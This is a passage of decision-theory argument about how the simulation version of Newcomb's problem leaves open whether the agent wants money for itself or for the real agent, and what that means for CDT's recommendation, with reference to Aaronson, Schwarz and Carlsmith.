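The best answer for a defender of the simulation argument is that concern for the real agent was always part of the problem. But Newcomb's problem is stated for a person in front of the boxes who wants money, and, as Aaronson pointed out, it doesn't specify what a simulation of that person wants. Once there are two instances, the money that counts could be the choosing instance's or the real agent's, and the original problem supports both readings equally.

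The wording of the problems supports this. In the version with transparent boxes, Schwarz writes only that each participant wants as much money as possible, which leaves open whether a simulation is a participant. When he describes the twins, he adds that neither cares what happens to the other. Carlsmith also says that his twins don't care about copies of themselves, but he doesn't say anything like this when he first introduces Newcomb's problem. Writers state whose welfare counts in the twin dilemma because it obviously involves two people. The simulation version of Newcomb's problem also involves two, but writers use a description taken from the original problem, which involves only one.

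On this reading the simulated agent has the goal that the problem gave it and isn't being generous, much as someone bidding for a client wants the client to get the painting. Nor is the defender adjusting utilities to get the right act, since the goal is fixed before anyone applies a decision theory and is the same under CDT and EDT. This is a better defence than telling a selfish agent to care about its copy, but it supports a narrower claim, that CDT recommends one box to everyone who might be the simulation and wants the money to go to whoever faces the real boxes.

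Aaronson noticed a problem with this reading when he compared Newcomb's problem with Dr. Evil. An agent whose only goal is the real agent's payout would accept a painful simulation to get the real agent one more dollar. Few people who say they want the money mean that. A more natural goal would include avoiding the simulated agent's pain, and we would then need to know how much weight to give that pain.

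Newcomb's problem doesn't specify whether the agent wants the money for its own instance or for the real agent. Both readings are equally faithful to the problem, so Carlsmith is also free to choose the first. He needs only one legitimate version in which CDT recommends two boxes and taking one is the better choice. A defender of CDT can say that this is a different version of Newcomb's problem, but a general theory of rational choice has to cover it too. In the twin dilemma, Carlsmith doesn't have to choose a reading, because the description already specifies that each twin wants the money only for itself.
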